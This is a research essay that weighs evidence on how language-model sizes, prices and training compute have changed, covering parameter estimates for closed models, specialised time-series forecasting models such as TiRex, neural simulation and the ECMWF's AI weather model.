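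DeepSeek's two V4 models give a more realistic comparison. The larger, Pro, has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and the smaller, Flash, has 13 billion out of 284 billion. Counting active parameters alone, Flash can generate about 3.8 times as many tokens as Pro with the same compute. DeepSeek's figures imply that this ratio falls to about 2.7 on a text of a million tokens, where attention takes up a larger share of the compute. If Flash has to exceed that ratio to reach the same answer, it uses more compute than Pro.

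When allowed to reason more, Flash came close to Pro on reasoning tests. It still did worse on tests of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size, and on the hardest agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps.

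## How far models have shrunk, and where they have grown again

The smallest language model that can reach a given test score is far smaller now than in 2022. The best models also shrank for a while after GPT-4, according to available estimates, but they have probably grown again. The first trend better supports the "smaller models" reading of Hochreiter's third phase, and it can continue however large the best models become.

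### The smallest model for a given score

The best-known figures come from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, and use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. According to Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), the smallest model to score above 60 per cent in 2022 had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters had passed the same threshold. These figures compare parameter counts, not training compute.

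The 142-fold reduction is too large because it is measured from the wrong model. Hoffmann and colleagues reported in March 2022 that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is about 18-fold in two years, or one halving every six months.

Xiao and colleagues proposed a general rule for such reductions in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). It concerns a model's capability density:

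density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual count. The effective count is how many parameters a model from a reference series would need to get the same score, so a 4-billion-parameter model that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version of the study published in 2025 gives 3.5 months. At either rate, a developer could match a given model a year later with less than a tenth of its parameters.

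The densing law also measures parameters rather than compute. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence suggest that density may have risen because developers spent ever more compute on training small models, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. They also object that the reference models were tiny and built by Xiao's own team. Xiao and colleagues concede that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so their densities are only relative.

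More recent data suggest that small models have kept improving. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) collected companies' published scores for open-weight models dating from September 2023 to June 2026 and estimated how fast scores rose among models of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice test of physics, chemistry and biology, the gain was about 2 percentage points a month, so a 33-billion-parameter model would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size from a year earlier. The gain was about 10 points a year on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 7 on MMLU itself. Each estimate is based on only 25 to 30 models.

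### Training compute and price

Algorithmic progress usually means a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given performance, which Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the saving came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and that the saving grows with scale, so small models have gained less than large ones. Neither result shows that models got smaller, because a developer can use a better method to train the same number of parameters on less data.

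Price is easier to observe than size or compute, since companies publish it. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. In a summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put the yearly fall at 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The cost of a given score fell by 66 per cent a quarter when models first reached it, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge more for a new ability before competitors catch up.

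Roodman and Bye's most striking example is the falling price of scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond. An OpenAI model released on 31 January 2025 could do it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall by their calculation.

Part of that fall may come from a price cut unrelated to the model itself. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reports that OpenAI announced Luna on 26 June 2026 at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 on 30 July. The 18 months end at about the date of the cut, so the cut may account for a factor of five. Woolf notes that without it, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. V4 Pro is one of the largest open-weight models, so a very large model can also be cheap.

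In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 listed prices from across the market with 4,605 test scores and found a much slower decline. At constant quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because token use grew faster with reasoning models than the price per token fell. Roodman's result can still be right, because it tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while many customers move to newer models that do more work on each task.

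Expressed as yearly rates, the estimates differ widely:

| Source | What it measures at fixed performance | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, on the AI Index | Parameters | 12-fold (4-fold if measured from Chinchilla) |
| *Densing Law of LLMs* | Parameters | 11- to 12-fold |
| Scientific American, on the AI Index | Price per token | 19-fold |
| Epoch AI, an earlier estimate | Price per token | 9- to 900-fold, depending on the test and score |
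| Roodman | Price of reaching a test score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token | 2-fold |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | None |

A model's listed price is not a reliable guide to what a customer will pay. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32 per cent of the pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use. The listed price of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 80 per cent lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it cost 38 per cent more across all the tasks.

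Models that reach a fixed score have become cheaper, but Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models.

### Why small models can look better than they are

Sixty per cent on MMLU is a low bar. Each question has four options, so a model that could answer 47 per cent of the questions correctly and picked at random on the rest would average about 60 per cent. Two models that reach this score may differ greatly on harder work.

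A more serious problem is contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data, so the model can remember answers instead of working them out. The comparisons above set an old large model against a new small one, and the new model's developer has had more time to include the test in the training data, deliberately or not. Contamination therefore tends to exaggerate how far models have shrunk. Sutskever suspects that companies also choose training problems resembling well-known tests, which would have the same effect.

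In Zhu's study, removing the tests that an audit had flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged but shifted the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original 0.73. So trends over time can be badly wrong even when the ranking of models is sound.

Longer reasoning, which costs more computation per answer, probably explains some of the improvement too, especially on tests such as GPQA Diamond.

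The tests are also narrow. Most of them measure reasoning and common knowledge, whereas Li designed a test of obscure facts that a model cannot work out. Its 1,400 questions span seven levels of difficulty. For example, a model must name the capital of Norway at the easiest level, the year Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810) at the fifth, and the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) at the hardest.

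Li reasons that a fact of this kind takes up space. If an institution could date from any year between 1500 and 2025, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Experiments by other researchers suggest that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a founding year needs a few parameters however good the training method is. Skills such as grammar or algebra are different, because one compact procedure can be used to answer many questions.

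The results fit this reasoning. Li tested 100 open-weight models with known sizes and release dates and found that ten times as many parameters added about 15 percentage points to the score. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts as well, each doubling would add about 4.5 points, and models of a given size would gain 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no gain. For example, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 46.5 per cent, and the later Gemma 4 with 31 billion scored 47.0.

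Benjamin and Lawrence checked this result in several ways, and it held up each time. But they reject Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues did not design the law for the recall of rare facts. Small models have improved at many tasks but still recall obscure facts about as poorly as before. DeepSeek's two V4 models showed the same split between reasoning and factual knowledge.

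A model that can search a database doesn't need to store a museum's founding year or the part numbers in a factory's catalogue. But a model that has to answer from memory needs more parameters, and Li found that extra reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average.

### The size of the best models

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, released in March 2023, but Erdil estimates it at about 1.8 trillion. The sizes of later closed models are also undisclosed, so comparisons between them rely on outside estimates.

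Erdil estimated model sizes from speed and price, by modelling how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run networks of different sizes. In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. It served GPT-4 Turbo at no more than 55 tokens per second and charged $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, was about 400 billion.

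Models with public sizes give better evidence of the shrinkage. By late 2024, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) outperformed the original GPT-4 overall. The AI Index still found that notable models were growing on average, but that average can rise even if the few leading models shrink.

The return to larger models began poorly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, an Epoch AI analyst believed that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The article attributed this to a shortage of chips and the cheaper gains then available from training models to reason, and predicted larger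 training runs once new data centres opened.

The return to large sizes is documented for open-weight models. The largest that Erdil mentioned in December 2024, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters. In 2026, Kimi K2.5 had about 1 trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 1.6 trillion. But Llama 3.1 used all its parameters for every token, while V4 Pro uses 49 billion. V4 Pro has about four times as many parameters in total but uses about an eighth as many per token, so it needs less computation for each one.

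### Estimating size from obscure facts

For closed models, Li turned the test of obscure facts into a way of estimating size. Scores and sizes for 93 open-weight models gave this line:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

A is the share of questions a model answers correctly, averaged over the seven levels, and N is its number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, which gives an N of about 4,700, or 4.7 trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters, so the estimates refer to total size.

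An error of one percentage point in the score changes the estimated size by about 16 per cent. Li's 90 per cent range runs from about a third of each estimate to three times the estimate. Even that range is probably too narrow for the biggest models, since very few of the open-weight models had a trillion parameters or more and none had over 1.6 trillion.

| Model | Estimated parameters (trillions) | 90 per cent range (trillions) |
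|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.19–2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.12–1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 | 0.94–9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 0.68–6.9 |
| Grok-3 | 2.1 | 0.64–6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 0.61–6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.50–5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |

The first two rows apply Li's formula to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the others are Li's own estimates. Erdil's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o both fall within the ranges in the table. But by Li's formula GPT-4 was only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, compared with about nine times by Erdil's figures. The large shrinkage of 2023 and 2024 is therefore less certain for OpenAI's models than it appears from their speed and price.

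Li's first version gave much higher figures, 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6, which circulated widely. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two main faults. First, about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, such as questions about researchers who share a name. Second, the code scored the hard levels incorrectly. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so small models, which guess a lot, should have had negative scores on those levels. According to the paper, these negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero.

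That replacement raised the scores of small models and flattened the line relating score to size. A score ten percentage points higher then multiplied the estimated size by 4.8, compared with 2.3 under the scoring the paper described. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence presented this figure as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as the model's true size.

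Li responded by removing 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers, which produced the figures in the table. The new scoring fits the open-weight models better than the original penalty does when negative scores count, which favours the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters over 1.5 trillion. But a good fit below 1.6 trillion parameters is weak evidence about larger models. In Li's checks, estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from about 1 to 4.9 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule.

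Refusals also make the estimates too low, because a refused question earns no credit even if the model could have answered it correctly. Li's formula gives Claude Opus 4 only about 49 billion parameters, which is implausible for what was then Anthropic's largest model. Without extended reasoning, the estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower limits.

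### Erdil's two predictions

In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80 per cent chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. These models were probably due in the first half of 2025.

Li's central estimates mostly support this. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and GPT-5 above 1.8 trillion parameters, and the Claude 4 models below that, perhaps only because of refusals. Since Li's method may be biased, comparing these models with GPT-4 on the same test is fairer. The first four all scored higher than GPT-4, by margins that correspond to roughly three to five times as many parameters. But if the errors in two estimates are independent, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of about five. The prediction was probably right, but the evidence is too weak to count it as a clear success.

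Erdil's second prediction was that the largest models had a 60 per cent chance of growing less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared. That period runs until about the middle of 2028, so it is too early to score the prediction. Li estimates that size a little more than doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, though it dipped in between, to roughly 0.6 to 1.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Growth has therefore stayed well below tenfold so far, although these estimates do not cover GPT-6.

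Erdil also guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and longer reasoning would be better for most customers than models with 100 trillion. Current hardware could run a 100-trillion-parameter model, but Erdil estimated that it would be priced at about $3,000 per million output tokens, which could approach the cost of hiring a person. Li's largest estimate, 5.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 Pro, is far below 100 trillion.

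## Specialised models in industry

Hochreiter's fourth claim is that AI is entering an industrial phase, and his fifth is that this phase favours efficient, specialised models. Models for sensor data and weather prediction support the fifth claim fairly well, but language models support it much less. In time-series forecasting, the example Hochreiter uses most, his group's model was competitive with Amazon's, but a larger model from Google took the lead in 2026.

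### What TiRex does

TiRex forecasts time series. A user gives it past measurements, such as the hourly load on a power grid, and it predicts the next few dozen or few hundred values. The model cuts the history into patches of 32 measurements and treats each patch much as a language model treats a token. For every future step it returns nine quantiles instead of a single number. If the 90 per cent quantile for noon tomorrow is 480 megawatts, the model estimates a 90 per cent chance that the load will be lower. A grid operator can use the upper quantiles to decide how much reserve capacity to keep ready.

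Some forecasting models predict one patch, then feed that prediction back in as if it were data to predict the next, so early errors build up. TiRex instead treats the future patches as missing values. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits this approach with making its long forecasts more stable.

The current version, TiRex-2, can forecast several series together and use covariates, which are related series such as the outdoor temperature or a calendar of planned shutdowns. It uses 38.4 million parameters for a single series and another 44.1 million for several. NXAI trained it on two NVIDIA H100 chips. Good collections of related series are scarce, so the team made its own by linking unrelated series with formulas, for example by making one follow another after a delay.

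TiRex is a "foundation model", meaning that it is trained once on many kinds of time series and can then forecast new ones without further training. It is specialised only in that it handles nothing but numbers over time, which can come from a pump, a shop or a stock exchange.

### TiRex against its competitors

In his Exner lecture in November 2025, Hochreiter said that TiRex outperformed models from Amazon, Salesforce, Google and Alibaba. The abstract, which the Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation published on 16 October, names the companies but not the models or the benchmark.

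The usual benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has 97 tasks. They vary in subject, frequency of measurement, number of series and length of forecast (*GIFT-Eval*, 2024). Scores compare a model's error with that of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the last cycle, for example by using yesterday's readings as the forecast for today. A score of 0.70 means that the model's error is 30 per cent lower. Salesforce, which launched the leaderboard, also builds a competing family of models, as its *Introducing Moirai 2.0* explains. The team behind a second benchmark, fev-bench, shares several members with the team behind Amazon's Chronos models. NXAI's good results are more convincing because its rivals designed the tests.

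Hochreiter's claim was already doubtful on the day of the lecture. Amazon's Chronos-2 had come out in October 2025, and NXAI later reported fev-bench scores (higher is better) of 47.3 for Chronos-2, 42.6 for the original TiRex and 42.2 for Google's TimesFM-2.5. TiRex was level with Google's model, which has nearly six times as many parameters, but clearly behind Amazon's.

TiRex-2 closed most of the gap. It scored 45.5 on fev-bench and beat Chronos-2 on 51 per cent of the tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 41 to 60, so neither model clearly won more often. TiRex-2 did better than Chronos-2 when the covariates covered only the past, but worse when some were known in advance. It also took about a third as long as Chronos-2. Against the other models NXAI tested on fev-bench, which included Salesforce's Moirai 2 but none from Alibaba, it won at least 65 per cent of the tasks.

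On GIFT-Eval, the comparison between NXAI's TiRex-2 and Amazon's Chronos-2 depends on the training data, because Chronos-2 was trained on the part of the benchmark set aside for that purpose. NXAI therefore trained two versions of TiRex-2, and both had a small lead over the corresponding version of Chronos-2 (lower scores are better). The version trained without this data scored 0.697, against 0.720 for a version of Chronos-2 also trained without it. The version whose training data matched Chronos-2's scored 0.678, against 0.698.

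The leader on GIFT-Eval changes often, partly because models can be ranked on different types of forecasting and within different groups. IBM Research has claimed first place in point forecasting with one model and in probabilistic forecasting with another, each time among models that met certain conditions. In July 2026 *RacineCast-1* claimed first place with a weighted average of four public models' forecasts, including TiRex-2 with a weight of 20 per cent.

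On 31 August 2026, Google released TimesFM-3, a transformer with 330 million parameters trained on more than a trillion measurements. Jain and Sen reported in *TimesFM-3* (2026) that it ranked first among pre-trained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and a third benchmark. They were evaluating their own company's model, but outside comparisons produced similar results. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorted benchmark tasks into eight categories and found that TimesFM-3 ranked first in at least five of them in every set of tests, ahead of Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.

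The comparison most relevant to Hochreiter uses industrial data. In *IND-Eval*, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 187 forecasting tasks from nine public sources, including oil wells, offshore drilling, a small power grid, a tablet press and the air compressor of a metro train. The team works for Cognite, an industrial software company with no model in the comparison.

| | TiRex-2 | Chronos-2 (Amazon) | TimesFM-3 (Google) |
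|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 38 or 83 million | 120 million | 330 million |
| GIFT-Eval error, matched training data (lower is better) | 0.678 | 0.698 | – |
| fev-bench score (higher is better) | 45.5 | 47.3 | – |
| IND-Eval error (lower is better) | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.713 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error on seven of the nine sources. TiRex-2 was best on offshore drilling by a small margin, but it was much the worst on a set of pipe-flow experiments, where it scored 0.957 and TimesFM-3 scored 0.617. Those experiments include control settings known in advance, and TiRex-2 also did worse than Chronos-2 on fev-bench tasks with covariates of this kind. The source of the data mattered more than the choice of model. Scores differed by 0.18 on average between two sources but by only 0.05 between two models on the same source, so a factory would learn more from testing all three models on data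 from its own machines than from any leaderboard.

By late 2026, TiRex-2 was one of the best forecasting models for its size but not the best overall. Its xLSTM design may matter most when the model is very small. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) compared xLSTM with other efficient designs under the same training procedure. xLSTM had the lowest error on GIFT-Eval at every size from 1 million to 40 million parameters, but at 80 million the designs had nearly the same error.

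### Forecasting on a factory controller

A forecasting model built into a factory machine has to be accurate, but it also has to update its forecast whenever new readings arrive, on a cheap processor with little memory. In *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026), Pichler, Podest and colleagues, including Hochreiter, tested nine models against these requirements on a data-centre GPU, a Raspberry Pi 5 (a small hobby computer) and two Beckhoff industrial controllers.

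Chronos-2 reprocesses the whole history at every update, and TimesFM-2.5 needs more memory with every reading. TiRex-2, which has a fixed-size memory, took about 120 milliseconds per update on the Raspberry Pi, whether it had seen a few hundred readings or a million. The largest model in the test, with 2.5 billion parameters, did not fit on the Raspberry Pi.

Each update covers 32 readings and takes the Raspberry Pi 120 milliseconds, so it can process about 270 readings a second from one sensor. That is ample for temperatures or power loads, but a vibration sensor that takes thousands of readings a second would need a faster chip or some preprocessing.

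The comparison over a million readings overstates TiRex-2's advantage, because a competing model can drop old readings and would lose little accuracy by doing so. None of the nine models became more accurate, on average, when given a longer history than it had seen in training. When Pichler and colleagues allowed old readings to be dropped, a 22-million-parameter transformer that kept only the last 2,048 took 141 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. TiRex-2 was slightly faster and scored about nine points higher on accuracy, which is a better argument for it than the million-reading comparison. But Pichler and colleagues did not test TimesFM-3, and NXAI lists streaming, the ability to update a forecast without reprocessing the history, as a feature of its "Pro" version and not of the free release.

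For some jobs, even TiRex is larger and more general than necessary. Wen and Chen (2026) compared foundation models with small models fitted to the equipment in question in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* One task was to recognise simulated jet engines close to failure. A model's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen bad stretch of data above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. A tiny neural network trained on healthy engines scored 0.957, while MOMENT, a general time-series model used without further training, scored 0.731. The tiny network took up 14 kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of MOMENT's size, and answered in 0.3 milliseconds, compared with 13 for MOMENT.

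A simple statistical method also beat MOMENT at identifying faulty pumps by their sound. But TimesFM-2.5 forecast the electricity use of buildings with lower errors than models fitted to each building. Wen and Chen did not test TiRex or fine-tune any of the foundation models, so a fairer comparison might give closer results. Their results still suggest that a company with plenty of recordings from its own healthy machines should try a very small model first. Foundation models are more useful where such data is missing, for example on a newly installed machine.

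### Evidence of use in plants

Benchmarks don't measure whether factories use a model, and there is little evidence that they use TiRex. Netural, whose chief executive also runs NXAI, wrote in April 2026 that warehouses "stand to save" several million euros a year through TiRex's stock forecasts, but named no warehouse that had done so. The original model had 580,035 downloads in one month, according to NXAI's page on Hugging Face. This shows that developers are interested in it, but automated systems often download the same model many times, and download counts don't show where the model runs. The robot memory that NXAI and NEURA Robotics announced in November is still in development.

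Other companies report larger deployments. According to a customer story published by NVIDIA, the machine-monitoring company Tractian answers 500 million requests a day with 50 specialised AI agents, saves customers $6,000 a year per monitored machine and prevents a failure about every 15 minutes. Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures, and nobody can directly observe how many machines would have failed without a warning. If the figures are roughly right, specialised AI is already a routine industrial service. But Tractian trains its models on NVIDIA's data-centre chips and works with Oracle's cloud service, so this example is stronger evidence for specialised models than for small models that run inside machines.

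### Neural simulation

Before time series, Hochreiter's main industrial example was simulation. A conventional program divides a fluid into cells, or a powder into particles, and calculates the forces on each one over many tiny time steps. A neural simulator learns from the results of such programs and predicts the outcome directly. Hochreiter's figure of a 1,000- to 10,000-fold speedup is plausible, but how useful the speedup is depends on the program it is measured against, the simulator's accuracy and the cost of training.

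Much of a neural simulator's reported speed-up can come from the choice of baseline. Making the cells of a three-dimensional simulation twice as wide leaves an eighth as many cells and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the work falls 16-fold. Cells about 5.6 times as wide reduce it roughly 1,000-fold. A neural simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the fine simulation, but is only as accurate as the coarse one, is therefore no faster than a standard method of equal accuracy. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews 76 papers that reported beating a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79 per cent) used a weak baseline, such as a slow method or one run at needlessly high accuracy.

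The accuracy of neural simulation is hardest to check in the cases where it could be most useful. *NeuralDEM* (Alkin and colleagues, 2024), from NXAI and its academic partners, simulates a reactor in which gas flows through 500,000 particles. Hochreiter puts the limit for conventional methods at about a million, so the team could compare the network with a conventional simulation. By his account, no such simulation is available as a reference for the hundreds of millions of particles in his abstract, so engineers would have to rely on measurements from real equipment or on smaller cases.

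The network learns from examples produced by the slow program, so the computing time needed to prepare it matters. If one conventional simulation takes 10 hours and the network needs 200 of them, producing the examples takes 2,000 hours. The network therefore breaks even after about 200 uses, plus however many it takes to offset the training itself. A speed-up of 10,000 instead of 1,000 barely changes this, since the network saves almost the full 10 hours per use either way. The extra speed is valuable when an engineer wants to try thousands of designs or a controller needs an answer while the process is running. A plant that needs only 50 simulations of one reactor would use less computing time with the conventional program.

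### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting answers these objections better than any other kind of neural simulation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the world's best physics-based forecasting systems, so its AI model had a strong baseline to be compared with, and new observations test both systems every day. ECMWF put the model, called AIFS, into regular operation on 25 February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show how uncertain the forecast is.

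AIFS uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, then repeats the step to forecast later days. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20 per cent better than the physics-based system on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. The energy figure excludes training, and part of the saving comes from a coarser grid, with points about 28 kilometres apart instead of 9.

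ECMWF still runs its physics-based system, and AIFS depends on it. AIFS was trained on a record of past weather that ECMWF reconstructed with a physics-based model, and each new forecast starts from the conventional system's estimate of the current atmosphere. Small language models depend on large ones for distillation in a similar way. In both cases, the model that requires less computation handles most of the repeated work, but the more computationally demanding one still has to be maintained.

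AIFS is the clearest example of what Hochreiter describes in claim 5, a specialised model in daily use that needs far less computing power than the systems it competes with. It doesn't support his preference for recurrent networks, because it is largely a transformer.

### Small language models for agents

The case for small models in language work is based on agents, which carry out a job in many steps. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of these steps are narrow and repetitive. An agent may use its model thousands of times a day to turn a customer's message into the same six fields of a form, which requires no knowledge of unrelated subjects such as poetry.

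Belcak's team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, call a language model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. They argue that such models are already good enough for many steps, easier to adapt and much cheaper. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as one with 70 to 175 billion. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter gives nearly the same range, from a tenth to a twenty-fifth.

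"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" describes how a company could switch its agent from a large model to smaller ones. The company records the agent's requests, removes private data, groups similar requests, fine-tunes a small model for each group, and repeats the process as new requests come in. It keeps the large model for requests the small ones can't handle. The paper estimates that small models could take over 40 to 70 per cent of the calls in three existing agent programs. These estimates are judgements based on the programs' design, not results from replacing the models.

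Usage data suggests the opposite, at least for rented models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share, even though new ones kept appearing, while those with 15 to 70 billion were gaining share. The study could not sort closed models by size.

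This doesn't refute Belcak's team, because OpenRouter's data excludes models that companies run on their own hardware, where small models are most attractive. Counting tokens also favours large models, since a small model that sorts emails may write one word per email while a large one writes pages of code. But a developer on OpenRouter can switch to a small model by changing one line of a program, and would save money immediately. If small models were already good enough for most agent work, their share should at least have held steady.

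### When general models overtake specialised ones

A specialised model can also lose its advantage within months. In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model it had trained from scratch. About half the training text came from Bloomberg's own archive of financial documents, which no competitor could copy. GPT-4 came out the same month. Later in 2023, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* by Xianzhi Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT at judging the tone of financial news and much better at answering questions that required calculation from company reports. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out the names of people, companies and places.

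Bloomberg's data was valuable, but the questions also required reading and arithmetic, which GPT-4 had learned from far more general training. This is a small example of Sutton's bitter lesson, which applies less to vibration sensor data because no general language model has learned much about the bearings of a particular pump.

Even with sensor data, too much specialisation can make a model less accurate. Haugland and colleagues trained three versions of a small forecasting model on simulated data. The first used general-purpose simulations, the second used simulations designed to resemble two kinds of problem in offshore oil wells, and the third used half of each. On the first kind of problem, surges of liquid in the pipes, the general version had an error of 0.703, the specialised version 0.668 and the mixed version 0.639. On a broad selection of other series, the specialised version's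 error rose to 1.137, worse than repeating the last cycle, while the mixed version scored 0.826 and the general version 0.794. Each result comes from a single training run, but the three versions ranked in the same order on both kinds of oil-well problem.

### How many companies use AI

According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20.0 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. Eurostat asks companies what they use AI for, such as analysing text, recognising images or controlling machines, but not whether the model is small or large, or specialised or general. A law firm that summarises contracts with a chatbot and a steelworks that predicts furnace failures with TiRex would each count as one company using AI. The increase is therefore equally consistent with an industrial phase and with the continued spread of the large general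 models that Hochreiter assigns to the scaling phase.

### Which jobs suit which models

Small specialised models have the advantage when the job stays the same and either response time or hardware is limited. A controller that has to react within milliseconds can't wait for a reply from a distant data centre, and a machine in a mine or on a ship may have no connection to one. A narrow output, such as a temperature, a fault score or a category, also helps because the company can measure how often the model is wrong before relying on it. Tasks that use sensor data often meet all these conditions.

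Large general models are better when requests vary, when the answer depends on facts that nobody has supplied, or when a long job can go wrong in ways its designers didn't foresee. A maintenance department might well use both kinds, with a model of a few kilobytes to detect abnormal pump sounds and a large language model to read the manual, check the repair history and draft the work order. The small model would run all day and the large one perhaps twice a week, so which kind industry favours would depend on whether one counted runs, computation or money.

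The important question for claim 4 is whether anything has changed besides the amount of use. Factories had fault detectors and demand forecasts long before 2024, but most had to be fitted separately to each machine or product. A model that can forecast a machine it has never seen removes much of that work, which is a change in kind. AIFS, which moved from research into daily operation within a few years, is another example of such a change. But the evidence for forecasting models of this kind still comes much more from leaderboards than from factories.

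## Computing power across the three phases

In his abstracts, Hochreiter describes scaling as the growth of models and datasets but gives no figures for computing power, although it is one of the best-documented parts of AI's history. Training compute began to grow much faster around 2010, seven years before the transformer. It was still growing rapidly in late 2026, almost two years after Hochreiter first described the turn to industrial use.

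### Three eras of training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, together with the compute it took to train them. They divided this history into three eras:

1. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 18 months. (The paper also gives 20 and 21 months.) Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, accounts for most of this growth.
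2. From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled about every 6 months. Chips did not improve nearly that fast, so developers must have used more of them or run them for longer.
3. From late 2015, large companies trained some systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the time, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo. Training compute for these systems doubled about every 10 months.

The third era is doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues chose its systems by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical test, and had only 16 systems for their main estimate. When they looked only at systems that set a new record for compute, compute grew as fast before September 2015 as after. They wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction" between the third era's systems and the rest.

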